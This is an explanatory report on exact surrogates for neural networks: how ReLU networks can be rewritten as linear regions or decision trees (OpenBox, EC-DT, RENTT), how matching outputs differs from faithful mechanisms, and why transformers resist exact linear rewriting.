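# Exact interpretable surrogates for neural networks, and what counts as the true explanation

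## What it means to replace a network with a transparent model

A surrogate for a neural network is a simpler or more transparent model, such as a list of rules, a decision tree or a linear formula, used to describe what the network does. Most surrogates are approximations, whose outputs often match the network's or come close. An exact surrogate gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated set. It may still be a poor explanation, because it may be as hard to read as the network or compute the same outputs in a different way.

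A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for "cat". It computes these outputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. The results are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, which would leave much less to explain.

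Much of the work on exact surrogates concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It is defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a network of two ReLU neurons, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x. For x = 3 the neurons output 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they output 0 and 3.

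Unlike that network, larger ones can be black boxes, for either of two reasons that Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: the function may be proprietary, or it may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing the weights solves only the first problem. A reader who has every weight must still make sense of layers that feed into one another and individual neurons that often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Looking only for the largest weights can also mislead. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic, reports that the helpful and harmful connections in a trained language model are scattered across the whole range of magnitudes, so a naive reading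 of the raw weights can miss important ones.

### Same outputs, same steps

Someone who offers a surrogate may be claiming that it matches the network's outputs on all inputs, matches them on some inputs, or goes through the same internal steps. The absolute-value network shows how much these claims differ.

A network that computes the absolute value of x can be replaced by the formula √(x²), which gives the same output for every real number. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) calls two networks functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they produce the same input-output function there, and the term can be applied to a network and a formula in the same way. The simpler formula g(x) = x is functionally equivalent to the network on zero and the positive numbers, but on every negative number it is wrong by twice that number's size. It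 is therefore accurate to call g an exact surrogate only if the claim is limited to inputs of zero or more.

Networks with quite different weights can also compute the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two operations that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. One is reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, and the other is multiplying all of a hidden neuron's outgoing weights by a positive number while dividing its incoming weights by the same number. For example, 2·ReLU(x/2) can replace ReLU(x) without changing any output, so a single weight has little meaning on its own.

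The formula √(x²) does not show how the network gets its answer. The formula squares a number and takes a root, and the network does neither. Deleting the neuron ReLU(−x) changes the network's output for −3 from 3 to 0, but the formula has no corresponding part to delete. A surrogate has mechanistic faithfulness when its internal steps correspond to the network's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can put a list in order, and the sorted list does not show which one was used.

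The same gap appears in surrogates that researchers train in practice. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders, which replace layers of a network with a larger number of parts, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each part has a readable meaning. In the cross-layer version, a part can contribute directly to every later layer. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute a logical function of four inputs, true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer tests the two pairs, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its outputs for all sixteen possible inputs, but it did so as a lookup table from inputs to answers and never used its own second layer. The training objective favoured this outcome because it rewards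 accurate outputs and few active parts, regardless of the intermediate steps.

Matching outputs are enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers and has established agreement on every input that will ever occur. Anyone who wants to edit the network, or find out whether it works through a problem or has memorised the result, also needs the surrogate to follow the same steps. Most researchers check a surrogate only on a sample, and two mechanisms that agree on the sample may differ outside it. Olah trained a transcoder on the absolute-value network with one data point repeated for about 5 per cent of the examples. The transcoder acquired a part devoted to that point, although the network treats the point like any other. He describes the result as preliminary, but it required only repeated data and a preference for few active parts.

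Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to mimic a program that does not use it. Even a close match between the two models' outputs would not have shown whether COMPAS depended on race.

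### How much agreement, and over how much ground

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's over a stated set or distribution of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the correct answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats all the network's mistakes. Rudin notes that if a surrogate agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the network in the other 10 per cent of cases, and users who cannot tell which cases those are have reason to doubt the surrogate in every case.

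A surrogate's scope is separate from its precision. A global surrogate is meant to cover all the inputs the network may receive, while a local one covers a single input or its neighbourhood. For inputs between −1 and 1, the formula x² is a global approximation to the absolute-value network, with an error of at most 0.25. The formula g(x) = x works only as a local surrogate, because it is exact from 0 to 1 but gives the wrong sign for negative inputs.

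Ameisen and colleagues built a global and a local surrogate for an 18-layer language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The global version replaces one type of layer throughout the model with a cross-layer transcoder. It picked the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. The test set excluded predictions that the original got wrong or made with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. The local version applies to one prompt at a time. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and holds fixed certain other parts of the calculation, including the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. With these adjustments, its outputs match the original's exactly.

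That match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the surrogate works as the model does, and Ameisen and colleagues do not treat it as such. They tested mechanistic faithfulness by making the same changes to both models and comparing the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean changes in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. A surrogate can therefore match the model exactly on an input and still be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a slight change in its computation.

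### Working from the weights or from the answers

There are two ways to obtain a surrogate, and *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the established names for them. Decompositional methods start from the network's weights and rewrite what each neuron does, while pedagogical methods query the network and fit a model to its outputs. The choice depends partly on access to the network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that transparency typically requires full access to a model, whereas explanation methods, including surrogates, may have to rely on queries alone.

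The best-known early surrogates were built by querying the network. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a network. Across four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test examples. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by varying the input, recording the outputs and fitting a small linear model that gives the most weight to the variations nearest the original input.

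A fit to answers can establish agreement only at the points where someone asked, unless the inputs are few enough to try them all or something else about the network is known. The weights permit a proof that covers the whole domain. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Write each property as 1 if the tomato has it and 0 if not. The two hidden neurons are then:

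n₁ = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network classes a tomato as ripe when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero. For a medium red tomato, n₁ is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1 and the tomato is classed as ripe. A big red tomato gives the same values. For a small red tomato, or a yellow tomato of any size, both neurons give 0 and the total is −1. The network therefore reduces to a simple rule: a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. This rule matches the network's output for all six possible tomatoes.

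Both hidden neurons output 1 for the same two kinds of tomato and 0 for the other four, so the network in effect computes the same result twice and adds the two. The rule is functionally equivalent to the network but leaves out this duplication. The method behind the rule still applies to any ReLU network, because such a network divides its input space into regions and follows a single linear formula within each.

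### The precise account and the readable one

When a network has only six possible inputs, an explanation can be both precise and readable. In larger networks, more precise explanations tend to be harder to read. The weights are a complete and precise account of what a network computes, but nobody can read them. At the other extreme, "It classifies cats" is easy to read but doesn't help predict which photographs the network will get wrong. Useful explanations would have to lie somewhere in between, and methods tend to trade one quality for the other. For example, Lal and Mithal report that decompositional methods have higher fidelity than pedagogical ones but are harder to comprehend.

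Rudin holds that no explanation of a true black box can be perfect on this scale. Explanations "must be wrong", she argues, because an explanation completely faithful to what the network computes would equal the network, and one could then discard the network and keep the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues make the milder claim that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of the complete description of the model. The tomato network does not refute either position. Rudin would count it as interpretable all along because a readable equivalent exists. It does show that a network and its exact surrogate can differ greatly in form, and that the difficulty of reading the weights is a poor guide to whether a readable equivalent exists. Rudin's argument does not establish how many networks that look like black boxes have one.

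The first question is whether an explanation can be both exact and readable once a network is large enough to be worth explaining, whether it covers the whole network, part of it, or some set of inputs. The second is how anyone would know that a readable explanation was the right one. The interpretability researcher Jessica Rumbelow calls this the ground truth problem. In her example, two methods are used to explain a cat classifier. One reports that the network relies on ears and whiskers, and the other that it relies on eyes and tails. Checking these reports against the features people use to recognise cats would be a mistake, because the network may use others. The weights contain the answer, but they are what the two methods were supposed to make readable.

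## Rewriting a ReLU network exactly as linear pieces

Every ReLU network has an exact surrogate made of linear formulas, and anyone with the weights can write it down. A ReLU neuron in effect multiplies its sum by 1 when the sum is positive (on) and by 0 when it is negative (off). Both operations are linear, so all of the network's nonlinearity comes from neurons switching between them as the input changes. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Among inputs with the same pattern, no neuron switches, so the whole network computes one linear formula plus a constant.

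### Collapsing the layers into one matrix

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and biases of the hidden neurons, and W₂ and b₂ hold those of the output. For a given x, let S₁ be a square matrix with one diagonal entry for each hidden neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by S₁ keeps the sums of the neurons that are on and wipes out the others, which is what ReLU does to this particular input. S₁ can therefore take the place of ReLU, and the brackets multiply out:

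f(x) = (W₂S₁W₁)x + (W₂S₁b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂S₁W₁ is the effective matrix for that activation pattern, with a column for each input and a row for each output. Each entry gives the change in one output when one input rises by a unit and the pattern stays the same, so the effective matrix is also the network's gradient at that input. Each extra hidden layer adds a weight matrix and a 0/1 matrix. With two hidden layers, the effective matrix is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, which still has one column per input and one row per output. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) append a constant 1 to the input and store the biases in the weight matrices, so the effective matrix also includes the constant term.

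The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region of the network. Within a region, the sum that reaches any neuron, even one in a late layer, is a linear formula in the original inputs. The condition for that neuron to be on is therefore a linear inequality, such as 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 > 0, and a network with N hidden neurons has N such conditions. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) use this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* to prove that each region is a convex polytope, meaning that it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Some regions extend to infinity. Many of the inequalities are redundant because the others already guarantee them, and Chu and colleagues delete those before describing a region's borders.

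### A network with four regions

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, −1). If an input turns on only the first neuron, the diagonal of S₁ is (1, 0), so W₂S₁ is (1, 0). Multiplying by W₁ gives the effective matrix (1, 1), so the network's formula for that pattern is x₁ + x₂. Repeating the calculation for the other three patterns gives four formulas in all.

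| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Activation pattern | Effective matrix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2x₂ |
| positive | negative | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ |
| negative | positive | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | x₂ − x₁ |
| negative | negative | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

On a graph, the two diagonal lines through the origin cut the plane into four wedges. The table lists them in the order right, top, bottom, left. One test point from each wedge confirms the formulas:

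- At (3, 1) the two sums are 4 and 2, so the network outputs 4 − 2 = 2, and 2x₂ is also 2.
- At (1, 3) the sums are 4 and −2, so the network outputs 4 − 0 = 4, and x₁ + x₂ is also 4.
- At (1, −3) the sums are −2 and 4, so the network outputs 0 − 4 = −4, and x₂ − x₁ is also −4.
- At (−3, 1) the sums are −2 and −4, so both neurons are off and the output is 0.

Both formulas give the same answer on the border between two wedges. At (2, 2), for instance, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both equal 4. The output is therefore the same whether a sum of exactly zero counts as on or off.

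The same four pieces also fit into a decision tree, with one level for each neuron:

```
Is x₁ + x₂ > 0?
├─ yes: Is x₁ − x₂ > 0?
│       ├─ yes: output 2x₂
│       └─ no:  output x₁ + x₂
└─ no:  Is x₁ − x₂ > 0?
        ├─ yes: output x₂ − x₁
        └─ no:  output 0
```

Unlike in a textbook decision tree, each test here involves several inputs at once, which makes the tree "multivariate", and each leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed answer.

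Both branches have the same second test because the two neurons are in the same layer. In a deeper network, later tests depend on earlier answers. Suppose another neuron receives the output of f and computes ReLU(f(x₁, x₂) − 1). It is on when f > 1, which means 2x₂ > 1 in the right wedge and x₁ + x₂ > 1 in the top wedge. It is never on in the bottom wedge, where f = x₂ − x₁ is negative, or in the left wedge, where f = 0. Three neurons could in principle show 2³ = 8 activation patterns, but only six occur here. Those six patterns give only three distinct formulas, 2x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0, so a network can have more activation patterns than formulas.

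### What the conversions produce

Published methods express this mathematics in different forms. OpenBox, proposed by Chu and colleagues, produces a list of regions, each described by its inequalities and paired with the linear classifier that the network applies there. It runs every training example through the network and adds an entry whenever the activation pattern is new. For a network of a given size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples and the number of input features. If a later example has a pattern that is not on the list, OpenBox can compute the missing entry from the weights in the same way.

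Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks that distinguish ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in 28-by-28-pixel images. They compared it with LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each input. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly on 600 test images for each task. LIME's predictions were slightly off for the boots and bags and very different for the coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so they could not be probabilities. OpenBox also gave about half of the images exactly the same formula as their nearest neighbour, as one would expect when both images lie in the same region.

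Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, arrange the pieces as a tree. Their algorithm, EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), gives each hidden neuron its own level, as in the diagram above, then turns every path from the root to a leaf into a rule. For each path, it sets the outgoing weights of inactive neurons to zero, multiplies the remaining weights together, and collects the inequalities along the path. It discards rules that no input can satisfy, such as one that requires both x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁.

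The networks in their experiments had two hidden layers of five neurons each. One task was to classify points as inside or outside a circle, using only points near the edge. Ten neurons allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but the EC-DT trees had only about 13 rules on average over 100 trained networks. They agreed with the networks on every test point. Nguyen and colleagues also imitated the same networks with C5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from examples and tests one input at a time. Its trees had about 39 rules and a fidelity of 97.5 per cent. A ReLU network approximates the circle with slanted straight edges. EC-DT copies those edges, while C5 has to approximate each one with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts.

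Across Nguyen and colleagues' 20 tasks, the average number of EC-DT rules ranged from about 10 to 282, with 9 to 11 inequalities in each rule. In a rule for recognising human skin from the blue, green and red values of a pixel, one of the eleven inequalities is −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. EC-DT scored 100 per cent fidelity on every task, measured on test data or, for the two tasks without a test set, on randomly sampled situations. The researchers had pruned the trees before measuring this. The algebra guarantees fidelity on all possible inputs for the complete tree.

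They also built a hybrid, Extended C-Net, which uses the weights for most of the network but learns the final step from data. It usually needed fewer rules than EC-DT but lost some fidelity. On a benchmark about whether a balance scale tips, it needed about 9 rules and reached 97.5 per cent fidelity, while EC-DT needed about 20 and reached 100 per cent. C5 needed about 19 and reached only 84.6 per cent.

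Other conversions differ mainly in the networks they accept and the form of the result. Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) extends the tree to convolutional networks and simple recurrent networks. Monke and colleagues use effective matrices similar to Aytekin's but criticise earlier derivations for gaps such as leaving out bias terms. NN2Rules, Lal and Mithal's method behind the tomato rule, produces rules in terms of named categories. This is possible because its inputs are yes-or-no properties, and an inequality over such properties reduces to a list of allowed combinations. Villani and Schoots's *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) proves that every deep ReLU network can be converted into a functionally equivalent network with three layers, provided that some of the weights may be infinite.

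### How many regions there are

The number of pieces limits all of these methods. N neurons with two states each allow 2ᴺ patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96. A complete tree has a leaf for each pattern. But many patterns may be impossible, as in the three-neuron example. The number that can occur depends on the number of inputs, the number of layers and the training.

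In a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. m lines divide a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Two lines give four regions, as in the worked example, and 22 lines give at most 254, far fewer than the 4.2 million or so on/off patterns that 22 neurons could form if every combination were possible. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, every pattern can occur. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so ten neurons can produce all 1,024 patterns.

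Adding layers can increase the number of linear pieces much faster than adding neurons to a single layer. The absolute-value network from the previous section uses two neurons to fold the number line at zero, which gives two pieces. Subtracting 4 and folding again gives ||x| − 4|, which has four pieces. Subtracting 2 and folding once more gives eight. Each two-neuron layer doubles the count, so ten layers can produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21.

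A network like this needs carefully placed folds, which ordinary weights rarely produce. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, up to a constant factor. This holds for any number of layers. In the paper's experiments, the counts stayed near that level during training. With one input, the number of pieces then grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons instead of doubling with each layer. With 784 inputs, the bound is far too large to be useful.

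Chu and colleagues report that a trained network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons in three layers showed 266 activation patterns on its 20,000 training points. This is only slightly more than the 254 regions that a single layer of 22 neurons could produce. Their two image networks had ten hidden neurons each, so each had 1,024 possible patterns. The network for boots and bags showed 78, and the one for coats and pullovers showed 23.

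They attribute the small numbers to the way the states of later neurons depend on those of earlier ones. For the image networks, this can be only part of the reason. The first hidden layer had eight neurons and received 784 inputs, so if the inputs could take any values, these neurons alone would normally show all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of states. The low counts therefore reflect the training images, which occupy a small part of the input space, more than they reflect the number of regions in the network.

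Training also affects the number of linear pieces. Chu and colleagues trained a second version of each network under constraints that pushed the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. The count fell from 266 to 41 for the two-input network, from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers. Accuracy on the two image tasks hardly changed.

### Building only the branches that the data reach

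Monke and colleagues use the gap between possible and observed patterns to build much smaller trees. Their algorithm is called RENTT, for Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation. Like OpenBox, it looks at which patterns the data produce and ignores the rest. It goes through the network one layer at a time and does the following at each layer:

1. It works out which neurons in the layer are on for every data sample and adds these states to the sample's pattern so far.
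2. It collects the distinct patterns.
3. For each distinct pattern, it computes the new effective matrix from the previous one, using one more 0/1 matrix and one more weight matrix.
4. It adds a node to the tree, which stores the pattern, the effective matrix and the samples that reached that point.

The stored matrix gives the inequality for the next test, and the matrix at a leaf is the network's formula for that region. Many classifiers end with a function that turns scores into probabilities. RENTT leaves this function out of the tree and applies it to the leaf's result. The leaf matrices also provide the feature importance scores that Monke and colleagues propose as a ground truth for explanations.

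RENTT converted nine trained networks into trees, and each tree had the same error or accuracy as its network. Their individual outputs differed only by rounding error. Eight of the networks had hidden layers of eight and four neurons, for which a complete tree would have at least 4,096 leaves. RENTT's trees each had between 39 and 398 nodes, including leaves.

The smallest of these trees came from a network trained to compute |x|, a function that a tree with one test and two leaves could represent. A network trained on a linear function of three inputs, which needs no tests, became a tree of 48 nodes. The size of a tree therefore depends on how often the network's neurons switch, as well as on how complicated the network's function is.

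The ninth network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, predicted the type of forest on plots of 30 by 30 metres from 54 properties such as elevation and soil type. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 for each of the 581,012 plots in the dataset. No path through the tree is much longer than a hundred nodes, so it must have more than 70,000 leaves, each with its own activation pattern. The tree is too large for anyone to read through, even though its leaves cover only a tiny fraction of the 2⁹⁶ patterns that 96 neurons allow.

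Monke and colleagues ran RENTT and EC-DT on three small classification datasets, with ten trained models for each network size, and fitted curves to the results for the larger networks. RENTT's run time grew as the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and EC-DT's to the power of about 19. At these rates, doubling the number of neurons would make RENTT two to three times slower and EC-DT about half a million times slower. For memory use, the exponents were 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.7 for EC-DT.

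If these trends continued to 10,000 hidden neurons, RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while EC-DT would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The test computer had 96 gigabytes of memory, and EC-DT had already run out of memory on networks of modest size.

Much of RENTT's advantage comes from building only the branches that a given set of samples follows, whereas EC-DT begins by generating every branch. Each sample follows a single path, so a tree built from the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset can have at most 150 leaves, however many neurons the network has. RENTT's growth rates therefore apply to covering a fixed set of samples, and they do not show that rewriting a whole network now takes few resources.

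A tree built this way is exact beyond the samples, because each formula holds throughout its region. Any new input whose pattern is already in the tree gets the right output. An input with an unseen pattern reaches a test where the branch it needs is missing, so the tree gives no answer. Monke and colleagues mention two remedies. One is to add the branch when such an input appears, which requires keeping the original network. The other is to remove only the branches that no possible input could reach. The tree would then be exact everywhere, but building it would take considerably more time and memory.

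### Where exactness ends

The derivation works for any network in which every nonlinear operation consists of linear pieces. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of zero, and that number replaces the 0 on the diagonal of the switching matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so it can be written as one large matrix containing many copies of those weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a group, which a tree can find by comparing the values in pairs, with six comparisons for a group of four. A recurrent network unfolds into one copy of its layers for each step of the sequence, which multiplies the depth of the tree by the number of steps. Monke and colleagues derive all these cases but have implemented RENTT only for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the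 layer before.

A network that uses smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh in its hidden layers generally has no region, however small, with an exact linear formula, because the graphs of these functions are curved. Straight segments can approximate the curves, but the number of possible patterns grows quickly as the approximation improves. The error shrinks with the square of the number of segments, so making it a hundred times smaller takes ten times as many. With five segments per neuron, 12 neurons allow about 244 million patterns. With fifty, they allow about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

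A smooth function at the output is much less of a problem, because it acts after the last linear formula. Softmax, for instance, turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. OpenBox can reproduce a classifier's probabilities exactly by applying softmax to the region's linear formula. Softmax also keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class is still the one with the highest linear score.

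Softmax is a more serious obstacle inside a network. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use it in their attention layers. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, using weights it calculates from those tokens, so its output is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. Even without softmax's exponentials and division, these products would rule out linear pieces. For example, if both factors equal x, their product is x², which is curved everywhere.

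Most transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a list of numbers according to its own size or spread. A simplified version with two inputs computes x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²). Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged. A linear formula can behave this way throughout a region only if it is constant, but this result changes with the ratio of x₁ to x₂. Batch normalisation, an older technique common in image networks, is an exception because it rescales by fixed numbers after training, so it is linear and can be merged into a neighbouring weight matrix. For a transformer with softmax attention and ordinary normalisation, a set of linear formulas can approximate the network over a limited range of inputs but cannot match it exactly.

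## Exactly linear parts inside a nonlinear network

Linear pieces cannot reproduce a whole transformer exactly, but some parts of transformers and many other nonlinear networks are exactly linear. The claim that a network has a linear component is informative only if there is a rule for separating that component from the rest, because we can write any function as a linear map plus a remainder. For example, ReLU(x) = 7x + (ReLU(x) − 7x) for every x, but this is no reason to think that ReLU contains 7x.

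Three ways of splitting ReLU are less arbitrary:

- ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). The remainder is zero for every positive input.
- ReLU(x) = 0 + ReLU(x). The remainder is zero for every negative input.
- ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The remainder is zero only at x = 0, but it has no upward or downward trend if the inputs lie symmetrically around zero.

The linear component has a slope of 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on which inputs matter. A rule for choosing the component can require the remainder to be zero on a stated region, or require the component to be the best linear fit over a stated distribution. A rule can also define the component from the weights, as what one path through the network adds to the output.

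### A remainder that vanishes on a region

Within a linear region of a ReLU network, only one linear formula matches the network exactly, because two linear formulas that agree throughout a region are the same formula. This holds only if the region has some width in every direction. At a single point, infinitely many linear formulas give the right output, so choosing a linear map that is exact for only one prompt requires a further rule.

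A very small example comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released in January 2026. The network M(2,2) takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and should output the position of the second-largest, which here means the smaller. It is a recurrent network with two hidden neurons, ten weights and no biases. The neurons run once for each number, and at the second step they also receive their outputs from the first. The network computes a score, or logit, for each position and outputs the position with the higher logit. Only the difference between the logits matters, so let Δ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The network is correct when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₁ > x₀.

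ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. It computes:

First step: u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀)

Second step: p = ReLU(x₁ − u + v) and q = ReLU(−x₁ + u − v)

Logits: p − q for position 0 and q − p for position 1

For any number x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. This means that u − v is always x₀, so p = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Applying the same identity again gives p − q = x₁ − x₀. The two logits are therefore x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, and

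Δ = 2(x₀ − x₁)

For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5, then u = 3, v = 0, p = 2 and q = 0. The logits are 2 and −2, so Δ is −4 and the network picks position 0, which holds the 3.

This formula holds for every pair of numbers, even though the network's ReLUs switch on and off. A decision tree built by the methods of the previous section would have four leaves, one for each combination of the signs of x₀ and x₁ − x₀, and all four would contain the same formula.

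ARC's trained network is not linear overall. ARC rescaled the network's neurons, without changing its outputs, so that the input weights became 1 and −1. The other weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes. As a result, the plane of possible inputs divides into six sectors that meet at the origin. In each sector, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the sector.

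Some invented weights show how this happens. In the hand-built network, the connections from the first step to the second have weights of −1 and 1. Changing these to −0.5 and 1.5 gives the following formulas:

| x₀ | x₁ | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| positive | below 0.5x₀ | 3x₀ − 2x₁ |
| positive | between 0.5x₀ and 1.5x₀ | 4x₀ − 4x₁ |
| positive | above 1.5x₀ | x₀ − 2x₁ |
| negative | above 0.5x₀ | 3x₀ − 2x₁ |
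| negative | between 1.5x₀ and 0.5x₀ | 4x₀ − 4x₁ |
| negative | below 1.5x₀ | x₀ − 2x₁ |

This invented network also gives the right answer every time, but Δ is a multiple of x₀ − x₁ only in the two middle sectors, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In the other sectors, the two numbers are far enough apart that unequal coefficients do not affect the sign of Δ.

In M(2,2), the coefficients in the two middle sectors are equal only to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. Δ therefore changes sign along a line slightly off x₀ = x₁, and the network gets inputs between the two lines wrong. A slope difference of 1/2,048 is an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian here, so the two wedges between the lines together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws x₀ and x₁ from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), which favours no direction in the plane,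 so the predicted error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle of 2π radians. That is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. ARC considers M(2,2) fully understood by a standard it calls surprise accounting, which its largest well-studied network does not yet meet.

The trained and hand-built networks almost always give the same answer, but only the hand-built one computes exactly 2(x₀ − x₁). An exact description of M(2,2) needs a separate formula for each sector.

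### A path through the weights

A network can implement the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x with two neurons. One carries the positive values and the other carries the negative ones, so together they pass x on unchanged. Someone reading the weights can find such a pair without choosing any input region or distribution. The absolute-value network from earlier in this report uses the same two neurons, with the sign of one output weight changed.

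The bends cancel only if the two output weights match exactly. If they are a and b, the pair computes

a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(−x) = ((a + b)/2)·x + ((a − b)/2)·|x|

With weights of 1 and 0.9, this is 0.95x + 0.05|x|. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and nothing in the process requires two of them to be exactly equal, so pairs like this in a trained network will usually be only approximately linear.

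Some architectures include an exactly linear path by design. For example, a network with one neuron and a direct connection of slope 1 from input to output can compute x + ReLU(−x). This function equals ReLU(x), which a network can also compute with one neuron and no direct connection. We therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone whether a network has a linear path.

Transformers have a direct connection of this kind. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. The total starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that a matrix W_E assigns to each token. After the last layer, a matrix W_U turns the total into a logit for every possible next token. Because the layers only add to the total, the embedding is still part of what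 W_U receives.

Elhage and colleagues start with transformers that have attention layers but none of the ordinary neuron layers, known as MLP layers. They also leave out normalisation at first. With one attention layer containing a single attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens), the logits after the latest token tₙ are

logits = W_U W_E tₙ + Σⱼ Aⱼ W_U W_OV W_E tⱼ

Each t is a list with a 1 for its token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Aⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token j, and the matrix W_OV determines what the head copies. Each additional head adds another term like the second one.

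The first term, W_U W_E, is the direct path. It is a table with a row for each possible next token and a column for each current token. Since this path carries no information from earlier tokens, it can only adjust how likely each token is to follow the current one. In a transformer with no layers, the best table approximates the logarithms of these probabilities in the training text. In larger models, other paths also capture some of these probabilities, and the direct path often handles cases that general grammar does not cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The direct path is exactly linear, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read in full.

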